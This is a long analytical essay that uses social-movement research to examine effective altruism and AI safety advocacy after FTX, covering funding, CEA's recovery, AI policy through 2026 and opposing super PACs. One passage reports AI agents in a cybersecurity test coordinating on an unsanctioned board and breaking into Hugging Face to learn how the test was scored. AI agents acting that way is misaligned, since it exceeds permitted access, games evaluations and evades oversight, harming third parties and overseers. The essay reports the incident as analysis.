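The sociologist Robert Michels published *Political Parties* in 1911, about socialist parties that preached equality but obeyed a few leaders. In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the book, he accepts that people can't form a collective will without organization, but argues that organization leads to rule by a few. Thousands of members can't edit a newspaper or negotiate with a government, so they hand these jobs to officials. The officials gain skills and information that the members lack, and become hard to replace. Their salaries and standing come to depend on the party, so they avoid anything that might lead the state to ban it. Michels expected such a party to last, but to make its own survival its main purpose.

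Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward took a harsher view in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), a study of unemployed and industrial workers in the 1930s and of campaigners for civil rights and welfare in the 1960s. They concluded that poor people win through "mass defiance" rather than the regular political system, as Dissent's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* explains. They argued that unrest never lasts long and that organizers waste it by signing up members and collecting dues. Politicians would rather negotiate with an organization than face riots, so they welcome it at first, then ignore it once the riots stop. Their best example is the National Welfare Rights Organization, which built a membership, won recognition and went bankrupt in 1975.

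*Disruption, Organization, and Reform* points out that many of the cities that spent most on relief, such as Rochester and Buffalo, don't appear in Piven and Cloward's account of protest. That weakens the claim that disruption raised payments. Piven and Cloward's argument also applies poorly to effective altruism, which never got its influence from disruption and so had no such influence to lose. Michels's warning is more relevant, because many effective altruists earn their living in the movement's organizations.

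Other research doesn't support a general rule that paid staff drive volunteers away. Kleidman (1994), who compared three peace campaigns, found three patterns in earlier studies of how professionals influence movements, and volunteer activism eroded in only one of them.

### The pro-choice movement after Roe v. Wade

The American movement for legal abortion won its main demand in January 1973, when the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, but the movement continued. To find out why, Suzanne Staggenborg reconstructed the histories of 13 pro-choice organizations in a 1988 study.

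Staggenborg distinguished professionalization from formalization, which people often conflate. An organization professionalizes when people who make a career of movement work take over its leadership. It formalizes when it adopts written procedures, a fixed division of labor and rules about membership. In her cases, mostly unpaid "entrepreneurs" founded the groups and thought up new tactics. Professionals came later and formalized the groups, partly because donors prefer organizations with stable procedures.

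Her main case was NARAL, which activists founded in 1969 to campaign for the repeal of abortion laws. It began as a loose group but became more professional and formal after Roe. *Movement and countermovement mobilization in the US abortion conflict* cites Staggenborg's finding that this change helped NARAL maintain itself, lobby and go to court. Informal groups were more fragile. The Chicago Women's Liberation Union, which distrusted hierarchy, dissolved in 1977, and the Reproductive Rights National Network dissolved in 1984. Informal groups rely on the energy of a few people and can stop when they tire, whereas formal groups have paid staff who keep writing to donors in quiet years.

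*Movement and countermovement mobilization* credits the movement's survival to its opponents as well as its staff, because attacks on clinics brought out local activists to protect the clinics and escort patients. Staggenborg (1995), in *The Pro-Choice Movement*, puts more weight on professional leadership and formal structure. NARAL had both salaried staff and a frightening opponent, so its history doesn't show how long the staff would have lasted without the opponent. We also can't estimate from thirteen groups in one movement how often professional organizations survive, and the larger statistical studies found no clear link between paid staff and survival.

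According to *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012), professionalization helped the abortion rights movement last but was associated with less innovation in tactics and strategy. Innovation came more from lone activists, such as those on the antiabortion side. Rewire News Group's *The Abortion Rights Movement Can’t Afford Amnesia* argues more angrily that nonprofits turned eager activists into donors and voters. This may be true, but many of those activists might have drifted away anyway. Professional organizations kept the movement going for almost fifty years after Roe but couldn't prevent the Supreme Court from overturning the decision in 2022.

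### CEA after FTX

CEA's recovery plan closely resembles the formalization that Staggenborg described. Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, write that they designed the 2025–26 strategy to reverse the movement's momentum after FTX, when "downward spirals" threatened its existence. In such a spiral, a bad reputation puts off recruits and donors, and the resulting decline makes the reputation worse. The strategy aims to grow the community, repair its reputation, find more donors and strengthen CEA itself.

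While CEA looked for a new chief executive, its board was open to changing the organization's direction. In August 2024 CEA recommitted to a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting effective altruism's way of choosing causes instead of one cause such as AI safety. This protects the movement's identity, but it also means CEA's recovery doesn't automatically bring more people into AI safety.

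The results for 2025 were uneven. Participation grew by more than twice the target. CEA's staff grew from 42 to 66, but 13 of the 38 people who joined had transferred from related organizations, so the net gain without them was 11. The operations team, which handles work such as finance, law and recruitment, grew from 5 to 16. Like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%, to $20.5 million, so a bigger budget alone doesn't explain CEA's growth.

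The work on reputation went less well. CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee and planned to have seven by the end of the year, but ended with three. Research by Rethink Priorities in early 2025 found that people familiar with effective altruism mostly viewed it favorably, about as much as a year earlier. Zach and Oscar don't claim credit for this, which may be due more to the passage of time than to publicity.

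To widen the movement's funding, CEA merged in July 2025 with EA Funds, which collects donations and makes grants through four funds. Its Animal Welfare Fund did very well. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk, was, like the other two, in "maintenance mode" because it had no full-time head. CEA planned to relaunch it under a new name. Until then, people seeking small grants for AI safety work had one fewer active alternative to Coefficient Giving.

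### Closures and separations

Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005, and it was one of the first academic groups to study the risks of advanced AI. The institute's own account describes years of conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. FTX did not collapse until two years later, so the dates don't support blaming it for the closure. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute's AI governance group had already left in 2021 to become an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

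FTX's bankruptcy caused the breakup of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and several other projects. Lawyers for the exchange could demand its donations back, and a claim against one project was a claim against the whole charity. Effective Ventures agreed to repay about $27 million, roughly what it had received from FTX in 2022, and announced in late 2023 that its projects would become independent. Giving What We Can left in 2024 and 80,000 Hours in 2025. Only CEA remained in early 2026, and it hoped to leave by the middle of the year.

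This breakup probably made the movement safer, though someone counting organizations might record it as part of the movement's decline. Suppose ten projects each have a 5% chance per year of running up a debt large enough to destroy the charity that houses them. If they share one charity, the chance of losing all ten in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If each has its own charity, the expected loss is half a project a year, and losing all ten at once is almost impossible. The drawback is that each project now needs its own lawyers and accountants, which is partly why CEA's operations team tripled.

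### The National Woman's Party

Verta Taylor described how American feminism survived with far less money and far fewer people. In a 1989 article, she argued that a small group of activists had connected the movement that won women the vote in 1920 with the one that emerged in the mid-1960s. Many histories skip the years between. Taylor called this survival "abeyance", a term the sociologist Ephraim Mizruchi had used for institutions that hold people for whom society has no other place. *Abeyance* (Taylor and Crossley, 2022) defines it as a holding pattern in which a movement sustains itself, and still challenges the authorities, in a hostile political and cultural environment.

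The group at the center of the study was the National Woman's Party, which Alice Paul had led since the suffrage campaign. The party's main demand was an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution. It had 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, about 4,000 by 1945 and 1,400 by 1952, of whom only 200 were active. A popular book of 1947 called feminists severe neurotics, and no other group still used the word "feminist" for itself. Taylor named five features that kept the party alive:

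- Long-lasting membership: many members had fought for the vote and stayed for decades, so the party could survive with few recruits.
- Strong commitment: members kept working for the amendment even though it left them isolated and had little chance of passing soon.
- Exclusiveness: the leaders preferred a small elite, and resisted attempts to expand the membership in 1947 and 1953. This kept out people who might have changed the party's goal.
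- Centralization: Paul and a small circle made the decisions, so the party could act without an active base.
- A rich internal culture: friendships, shared memories and a house in Washington gave members a reason to stay when politics offered them nothing.

The National Woman's Party handed its goal, its experience and some of its members to the next generation. Its members successfully lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to ban job discrimination based on sex. Four of the ten people who signed the original statement of purpose of the National Organization for Women (NOW) belonged to the party. Congress finally passed the party's goal, the Equal Rights Amendment, in 1972, but too few states ratified it.

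The features that protected the party also drove people out. Florence Kitchelt joined in 1943 and left five years later, explaining in a letter that the party asked for dues but gave its members "neither vote nor voice" (Kitchelt 1948). *Survival in the Doldrums*, by Rupp and Taylor, still lists her among the activists who kept the women's movement going in those years. She had left the organization but still supported the cause, and many people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" say the same about themselves. Rupp and Taylor describe the community as mostly white and middle or upper class. Its links to the 1960s movement were strongest with the liberal wing, which included NOW.

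Taylor's case is also a weak basis for forecasting because the movement she studied revived. Technocracy had most of the same features but never did. Howard Scott ran it until his death in 1970, and its loyal members wore matching grey suits, published their own magazines and preserved its doctrine well. The five features may explain how a small group lasts, but they don't show that other people will later want the ideas it has preserved.

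### Taylor's five features in 2023–24

Participation in effective altruism fell in 2023 and 2024, and many people who had used the name were embarrassed by it. If the movement was ever in abeyance, it was most plausibly in those years.

In Taylor's account, a movement's internal culture keeps people involved when everything else is going badly. Effective altruism fits this fairly well, since the conferences continued and members could still argue on the Forum or visit Trajan House, the movement's office building in Oxford. But its culture weakened along with the rest of the movement. Use of the Forum fell throughout both years, and Zach and Oscar say that morale was much lower then than in 2025.

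Members were committed, but most of them suffered much less from the movement's troubles than women in 1950 suffered for being feminists. Zach and Oscar mention a job candidate who hadn't wanted effective altruism on her résumé. She changed her mind after reading an April Fools' post that made fun of people who hide their ties to the movement. It's only one story, and CEA has an interest in telling it, but an awkward line on a résumé is a mild penalty, and a much smaller burden than the 10% pledge.

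How long members stay is harder to establish. Giving What We Can's pledge is for life, but CEA's figures don't follow individuals. Li and colleagues explain that CEA sorts people into levels of involvement each year using only what they did that year, so the 3,900 people it counted as committed in 2024 could have been nearly the same people as in 2023 or mostly new ones. Few members are old enough to have served for decades, as the suffrage veterans had.

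Exclusiveness is the clearest mismatch. Anyone can read the Forum, take an introductory course or sign a pledge, although CEA selects who attends EA Global and says it didn't lower its admission standards to reach record attendance in 2025. CEA also made growth the center of its strategy and revived student groups, including one at Stanford, whereas Alice Paul's circle blocked expansion.

Authority in effective altruism isn't centralized either. CEA wants a "leading role" in setting common goals but doesn't direct the other organizations, and the breakup of Effective Ventures removed a legal tie between several of them. The movement's members have no vote in how CEA is run, so Kitchelt's complaint would still apply. Money, which Taylor's list leaves out, is centralized. The National Woman's Party also had a rich patron, its main benefactor Alva Belmont, who provided the house it used as its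 headquarters from 1929, according to the National Park Service's *National Woman's Party*. The party still had a home after she died in 1933, but it also needed small donors, and in November 1967 it wrote to members asking them to replenish its funds (National Woman's Party 1967). Effective altruism's AI safety organizations depend on grants that a funder has to renew every few years, so losing a patron would hurt them much sooner.

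### Missed chances

A movement that turns inward to survive may miss chances to win something. Traci Sawyers and David Meyer raised this objection to abeyance in a 1999 study of the American women's movement. According to the summary in ANU's *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, they found that withdrawing from politics led to losses in public policy, and argued that activists could have mobilized successfully with a different strategy.

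ANU's own project on Australian feminism describes similar costs. Feminists won posts and programs inside the Australian government, but had trouble defending them once there was no visible movement outside it. But in 1976, activists in the Women's Electoral Lobby complained that journalists thought the movement was over only because it had left the streets, when its influence on policy was just beginning. It is therefore hard to tell from a movement's low profile whether it is missing its chances or using them out of public view.

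Effective altruism went quiet just as millions of people became interested in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The movement had been making arguments about AI risk for a decade, but two years after ChatGPT's release, CEA still had only one full-time communications employee. Effective altruism seems to have missed a chance to take credit for its early concern and recruit people who shared it.

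It's less clear that AI safety lost anything. AI safety groups could make the same arguments under their own names, and an effective altruist campaign might have reminded people of Bankman-Fried. To show that AI safety did lose something, a critic would have to name a decision in 2023 or 2024 that more public campaigning by effective altruists would have changed. Sawyers and Meyer's argument is also hard to test, because nobody can observe the effects of a campaign that activists didn't run.

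### Whether it was abeyance at all

Researchers usually reserve "abeyance" for much worse conditions than effective altruism has faced. *Social movements in abeyance in non-democracies* (2015) applies it to periods when a hostile political climate makes collective action very weak, using the women's movement under Franco's dictatorship in Spain as its case. Effective altruists were mocked and lost a donor, but no government stopped them from meeting.

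Effective altruism's fall in numbers was also far too small to match that of the National Woman's Party, which lost about 93% of its members between the end of the suffrage campaign and 1945. If effective altruism had fallen that far to reach the 3,900 committed people CEA counted in 2024, it would have had about 58,000 at its peak. CEA describes the declines of 2023 and 2024 as moderate.

Funding for AI safety doesn't fit abeyance either. There was a gap after the Future Fund closed, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made only $46 million in grants in 2024. In 2025 it made more than 200 grants totaling $157 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter refers to an earlier "slow start" by the team and attributes the increase to progress in AI, which had made safety experiments more practical and left funding and talent as the main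 bottlenecks.

Grantees also grew in a way that organizations in abeyance don't. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a $250,000 grant to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

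Staggenborg's account therefore fits effective altruism's commitment to AI safety better than Taylor's. Professional organizations with a patient funder kept working through the bad years and then expanded. Many people stopped publicly calling themselves effective altruists but carried on with the work, so at most the name was in abeyance.

The most useful warning sign for AI safety would therefore be a change in its main funder's intentions. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, is still by far the most important source of money. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Other donors supplied a little over $200 million of that, more than double their total the year before, but roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures. If that money stopped, many of the professionals would need other jobs, and AI safety work would rely much more on people willing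 to do it for little or no pay, as the National Woman's Party did. The years since 2022 give little indication of how many effective altruists would do that, because the largest funder never left.

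## Political openings for AI safety

Having enough money to survive bad years doesn't ensure that governments will listen to AI safety organizations. According to political opportunity theory, a movement's growth and success depend heavily on its political opportunity structure, meaning the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for the movement to gain access and win. If the theory is right, the success of effective altruists' AI advocacy depends more on who governs in Washington, Sacramento and London than on how well they recovered from the collapse of FTX.

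### Protest in partly open cities

In the late 1960s, some American cities had far more protest than others. *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger, 1972) tests two explanations. The first is that people protest out of frustration, most often where the government shuts them out. The second is that they protest out of impatience, most often where the government has begun to open up, because they can see that pressure might work but change is too slow. If the second explanation is right, protest should be rare under very closed governments, which crush it or make it look futile, and under very open ones, which make it unnecessary.

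Eisinger's team read local newspapers from 43 cities for May to October 1968 and found 120 protests against city governments. Of the cities with an elected mayor, 65% had three or more protests, compared with 31% of those run by an appointed manager. Black residents also protested more where they held closer to their fair share of council seats. Elected mayors and fairer representation are both signs of an open system. But protest was also more common where fewer workers were managers, proprietors or officials. Eisinger took this to mean that a small group held the skills and status needed for power. This mix of open and closed features fits impatience as the motive for protest better than it fits frustration.

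The study's evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Eisinger never placed the cities on a single scale of openness, so the study doesn't directly show that protest peaks at intermediate openness, and the form of government explained only 12% of the variation in protest. The study also found that officials met or spoke with protesters in 58% of cases but made concessions in only 15%.

### Five dimensions, and the "sponge" problem

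Doug McAdam and Sidney Tarrow, two of the theory's main developers, broke openness into parts. Their lists overlap, and together they give five dimensions:

- access: whether the government lets the movement take part in decisions
- shifting alignments: whether elections or new coalitions are changing who holds power
- divided elites: whether powerful people disagree with each other about the issue
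- allies: whether some powerful people take the movement's side
- repression: how far the authorities punish people for taking part

Other sociologists kept adding to the list. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) reviews the additions, which include international alliances, opponents' actions and the "libidinal opportunity structure". Meyer and William Gamson warned in 1996 that the concept of political opportunity could become "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment".

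A worse problem is that political changes that help a movement and those that threaten it can both count as opportunities. Meyer lists 11 studies that tested the theory against alternatives. Five supported it, four didn't and two gave mixed results, but two of the five supporting studies counted threats as opportunities. If campaigning for AI safety grows after a new president takes office, a supporter of the theory can credit an opening if the president is friendly to the cause, or a threat if the president is hostile.

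Threats sometimes mobilize people too. Meyer's research on American campaigns against nuclear weapons found that they drew the most support when government policy was most aggressive and officials were least willing to listen. Activists were least likely to campaign visibly when the White House welcomed them. Meyer argues that marginal groups need an opening before they can organize, whereas well-established, middle-class movements may protest only when officials shut them out. Effective altruists are much more like the peace campaigners than like marginal groups, so a hostile government might make them more vocal even as they lose influence.

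Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, tried to make political opportunity theory easier to test. They used yearly data on the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985 to separately predict the number of protests, the number of new civil rights organizations and the federal budget for the Commission on Civil Rights. They also distinguished structural changes, such as higher Black voter registration, from signals, such as a president mentioning civil rights in the State of the Union address.

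The same conditions often affected protests, new organizations and the Commission's budget differently. Each additional Black member of Congress was associated with about 15% fewer protests, perhaps because activists could now work through their representatives. Media attention to lobbying and elections was associated with more new organizations. The Commission's budget was higher under Democratic presidents and in years with more protest, but none of the signals predicted it. A president's favorable mention of civil rights was associated with fewer new organizations and, more tentatively, with more protests. Encouraging words from officials may therefore mobilize activists without changing policy.

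These results are fragile, because the full models used nine predictors for only 31 years of data. Democrats also held the House of Representatives in all 31 years, so the study can't show the effect of a change in party control. Its method is still useful for AI safety, because a forecaster who names the outcome and codes the political openings beforehand can't choose openings afterward to explain whatever happened.

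### From Bletchley to the state laws

In late 2023, AI safety advocates had more access to governments than ever. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Two days later Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models. All this happened within a year of FTX's collapse, while effective altruism's reputation was still badly damaged.

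In 2024 the main contest moved to California, where the state legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut those models down. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

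When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, anyone coding California's political opportunities that week would have marked them as closing. But Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice on how to regulate AI, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. No one could have known from the veto alone that it would turn out to be a step in a negotiation.

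The federal government reversed course in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But Congress didn't stop the states from acting. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and New York's governor signed a law similar to California's. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law. All three laws are much weaker than SB 1047's supporters wanted. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

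### The Hugging Face break-in and Congress

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of officials and the public to a problem. AI safety had one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

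Congress had started work on AI rules before the break-in. In early June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Its requirements include independent audits and incident reports, and are strictest for the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

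By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. This is consistent with the break-in having had an effect, but AI was also advancing quickly over the same months, so the order of events doesn't show how much of the change the break-in caused. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but thought the process might not be quick.

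### Trump, the midterms and Britain

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned loudly about AI that month, but Forlini notes that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. By early November he had softened, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

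In Meyer and Minkoff's terms, Trump's remarks are signals, and inconsistent ones, while the midterm elections are a structural change. Democrats won both chambers and will take control on 3 January 2027, gaining the power to subpoena companies and officials, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the candidates for Senate majority leader to ask for a "day-one plan" on AI, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

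Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 if every senator votes. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass a safety law that Trump accepts, or at least 11 and two-thirds of the House to pass one he vetoes. Washington is now partly open, the condition under which Eisinger's model predicts the most activity.

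AI safety also has an ally in Britain's current prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
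- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Slow talks could therefore delay British legislation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that the plan needs the United States and China to take part. Both countries signed the Bletchley declaration, but it wasn't binding.

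The table below codes the five dimensions for each year.

| Dimension | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Open: Biden's order and the Bletchley summit | Partly open: California passes SB 1047, but Newsom vetoes it | Closed in Washington, open in California and New York | Partly open: bills in Congress, a third state law |
| Shifting alignments | Little change | Closing: Trump wins the presidency | Little change | Opening: Democrats win Congress |
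| Divided elites | Yes: AI leaders disagree about extinction risk | Yes: AI companies split over SB 1047 | Yes: Republicans split over banning state laws | Yes: Altman and Amodei warn of risks that Trump plays down |
| Allies | Biden and Sunak | California legislators | State legislators | State legislators, Senate Democrats and Burnham |
| Repression | Low | Low | Low | Low, though officials attack effective altruism by name |

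Elites were divided and repression was low in all four years, so neither can explain why AI safety advocates did better in one place or year than another. Access and political alignments changed most.

### Where advocacy should go

From January 2025 to the midterms, AI safety advocates faced a mostly closed federal government, but they had receptive states, potential allies abroad and industry leaders who disagreed with each other. Under those conditions, political opportunity theory predicts that advocates will move to other venues instead of giving up. Moving takes fairly little effort, since someone who can brief a member of Congress on AI can also brief a state legislator.

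The three state laws fit this prediction, but California's campaign for AI legislation began before Trump returned to office, so some of the laws might have passed anyway. Spending on advocacy would be a better test. Suppose that in the year before the federal opening closed, AI safety groups spent $10 million on federal advocacy, $3 million in the states and $2 million abroad. The table shows three possible outcomes for the following year.

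| Federal | States | Abroad | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $8 million | $5 million | Advocates changed venues, as predicted |
| $4 million | $3 million | $2 million | Advocates gave up on Washington and went nowhere else, which contradicts the prediction |
| $20 million | $6 million | $4 million | Groups had more money, and the closing of Washington made little difference |

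Nobody has compiled these figures for AI safety, although lobbying disclosures would supply some of them.

For 2027, the theory instead predicts that federal advocacy on AI will grow, even if Congress passes nothing. The two parties will share power in Washington from January, and *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) found that divided government expanded opportunities for protest. If committees hold hearings and AI safety groups still spend no more in Washington than in 2026, the theory will have failed a fair test. Demonstrations are harder to predict. Eisinger's model implies more of them in a partly open system, but Meyer and Minkoff's finding about Black members of Congress suggests that activists who gain access may protest less.

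A new federal law could also override state AI laws, as both the June House draft and the September Senate draft would. If Congress did this and set only weak national rules, advocates would lose the venue where they have had the most success and would have to rely on the courts, foreign governments and the next Congress. An AI safety group might reasonably prefer no federal law to a weak one, even though its members have spent years asking Washington to act.

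### Advocacy and research funding

Political openings matter mostly for effective altruism's advocacy on AI, because research doesn't need officials who will listen. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025, as the federal government turned away from the subject, and didn't cite a political opening as a reason. American tax law also penalizes private foundations that pay for lobbying, so a foundation can't simply shift its research budget to lobbying when Congress becomes friendlier.

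One year of growth doesn't prove that research funding is independent of politics. Donors may have given more because the government was doing less, which would be another case of a threat mobilizing people. Grant documents could help settle this. If politics mattered, more of them should mention lost government programs as a reason for funding.

Political openings are more likely to affect research funding later, through what governments require or pay for. The FRONTIER Act and Van Hollen's plan would create demand for independent evaluators, some of which now depend on donations. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, though only part of that is AI safety. Suppose effective altruists give $20 million a year for testing models, and a new law makes AI companies pay for the same tests. Effective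 altruists favor neglected work, so by their own standard they should then move the $20 million to something nobody else funds. Their grants for testing would fall to zero, but companies would pay for the tests and another part of the field would gain $20 million.

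## Organized opposition and government hostility

The policies that AI safety advocates won in 2023 gave their opponents a reason to organize. By 2026, AI investors and executives had built large campaign funds to oppose strict regulation, and American officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Hostility like this can reduce a movement's funding and discourage recruits, but it can also persuade existing members to give more and work harder.

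### When countermovements arise

A countermovement is a movement organized to oppose another movement's goals. In a 1996 article, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued that one is likely to arise under three conditions:

- the original movement shows signs of success
- its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population
- political allies are available to help its opponents

A movement should attract the most opposition when it has won something but could still lose it. People rarely organize against a movement that is making no progress, and they may give up if it wins so completely that resistance looks futile. Meyer and Staggenborg expected countermovements to do well in countries such as the United States, where many separate bodies share power, because a side that loses in one venue can try another. They also thought opposition would last longer if its leaders could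 present the dispute as part of a larger conflict over values, as opponents of abortion did by linking abortion to the decline of the traditional family.

AI safety met the first two conditions by the end of 2023. Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit were signs of success, and stricter rules threatened the profits of AI companies and their investors. Opponents gained powerful allies in January 2025, when Trump returned to office. On this theory, opposition should have appeared around 2023 and become much stronger in 2025, which is roughly what happened. But it was easy to predict without the theory that companies would resist regulation. A better test is Meyer and Staggenborg's less obvious claim that when one side moves into a new venue, the other has to follow or lose there by default.

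### Costs and benefits of having enemies

A countermovement forces a movement to spend money on fights it didn't choose. It can also stop some levels of government from passing the laws the movement wants. In 1981 the Illinois village of Morton Grove banned handguns, and the National Rifle Association responded by campaigning for state laws that stop local governments from regulating guns. More than 40 states now have such laws, so gun control campaigners can no longer win much in city councils. AI companies are seeking something similar by asking Congress to override state AI laws.

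Hostility from opponents can also bring a movement members and money. James Watt, President Reagan's first interior secretary, called environmentalists a left-wing cult, and the Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled between 1980 and 1983. After President Trump barred travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries in January 2017, the American Civil Liberties Union raised about $24 million online in one weekend, around six times what it usually raised online in a year.

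Effective altruism would gain less from such a surge, because most of its AI safety money comes from one couple. If attacks on the movement led 1,000 more people to take the 10% pledge, and each gave $10,000 a year to AI safety, they would add $10 million a year, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The new members could matter more as staff, volunteers and advocates.

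### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", was the first movement to define itself against effective altruism, and its name parodies its opponent's. Pseudonymous writers started it online in 2022, and it became well known in 2023. Its supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible and think slowing AI down is more dangerous than building it. Its best-known advocate posted as "Beff Jezos" until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

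Verdon argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organize itself into systems that capture and use more and more energy, such as life, markets and AI, and that people should therefore help the process along. This argument is weak, since a tendency in nature isn't good just because it exists. Most supporters probably cared more about a simpler argument that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argued that AI will save lives, so delaying it will cause deaths. An effective altruist can accept both steps and still object that the argument leaves out the chance of a catastrophe, which could kill far more people than a delay would.

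Effective accelerationism had a shared identity and a clear opponent, but few organizations and little formal membership. It soon mattered less than the money behind similar views. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts American AI politics into six factions, and effective accelerationism isn't one of them. The closest is the "Tech Right", which believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. The accelerationists' program therefore gained funding and political access without depending on their name, and many effective altruists hope the same will happen to AI safety.

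### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, a month after the Senate refused to ban state AI laws, investors and executives turned to elections and launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network started with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a rival network, Public First, launched within months to counter it. This fits Meyer and Staggenborg's claim that each side follows the other into new venues. Other groups joined in, and the table summarizes Gage's account of the main spenders.

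| Network | Main backers | Aim | Record in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation under a single federal law | Lost the three competitive races it picked; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated nonprofit); Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for the leading AI developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
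| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a political liability | All 10 candidates they opposed lost |

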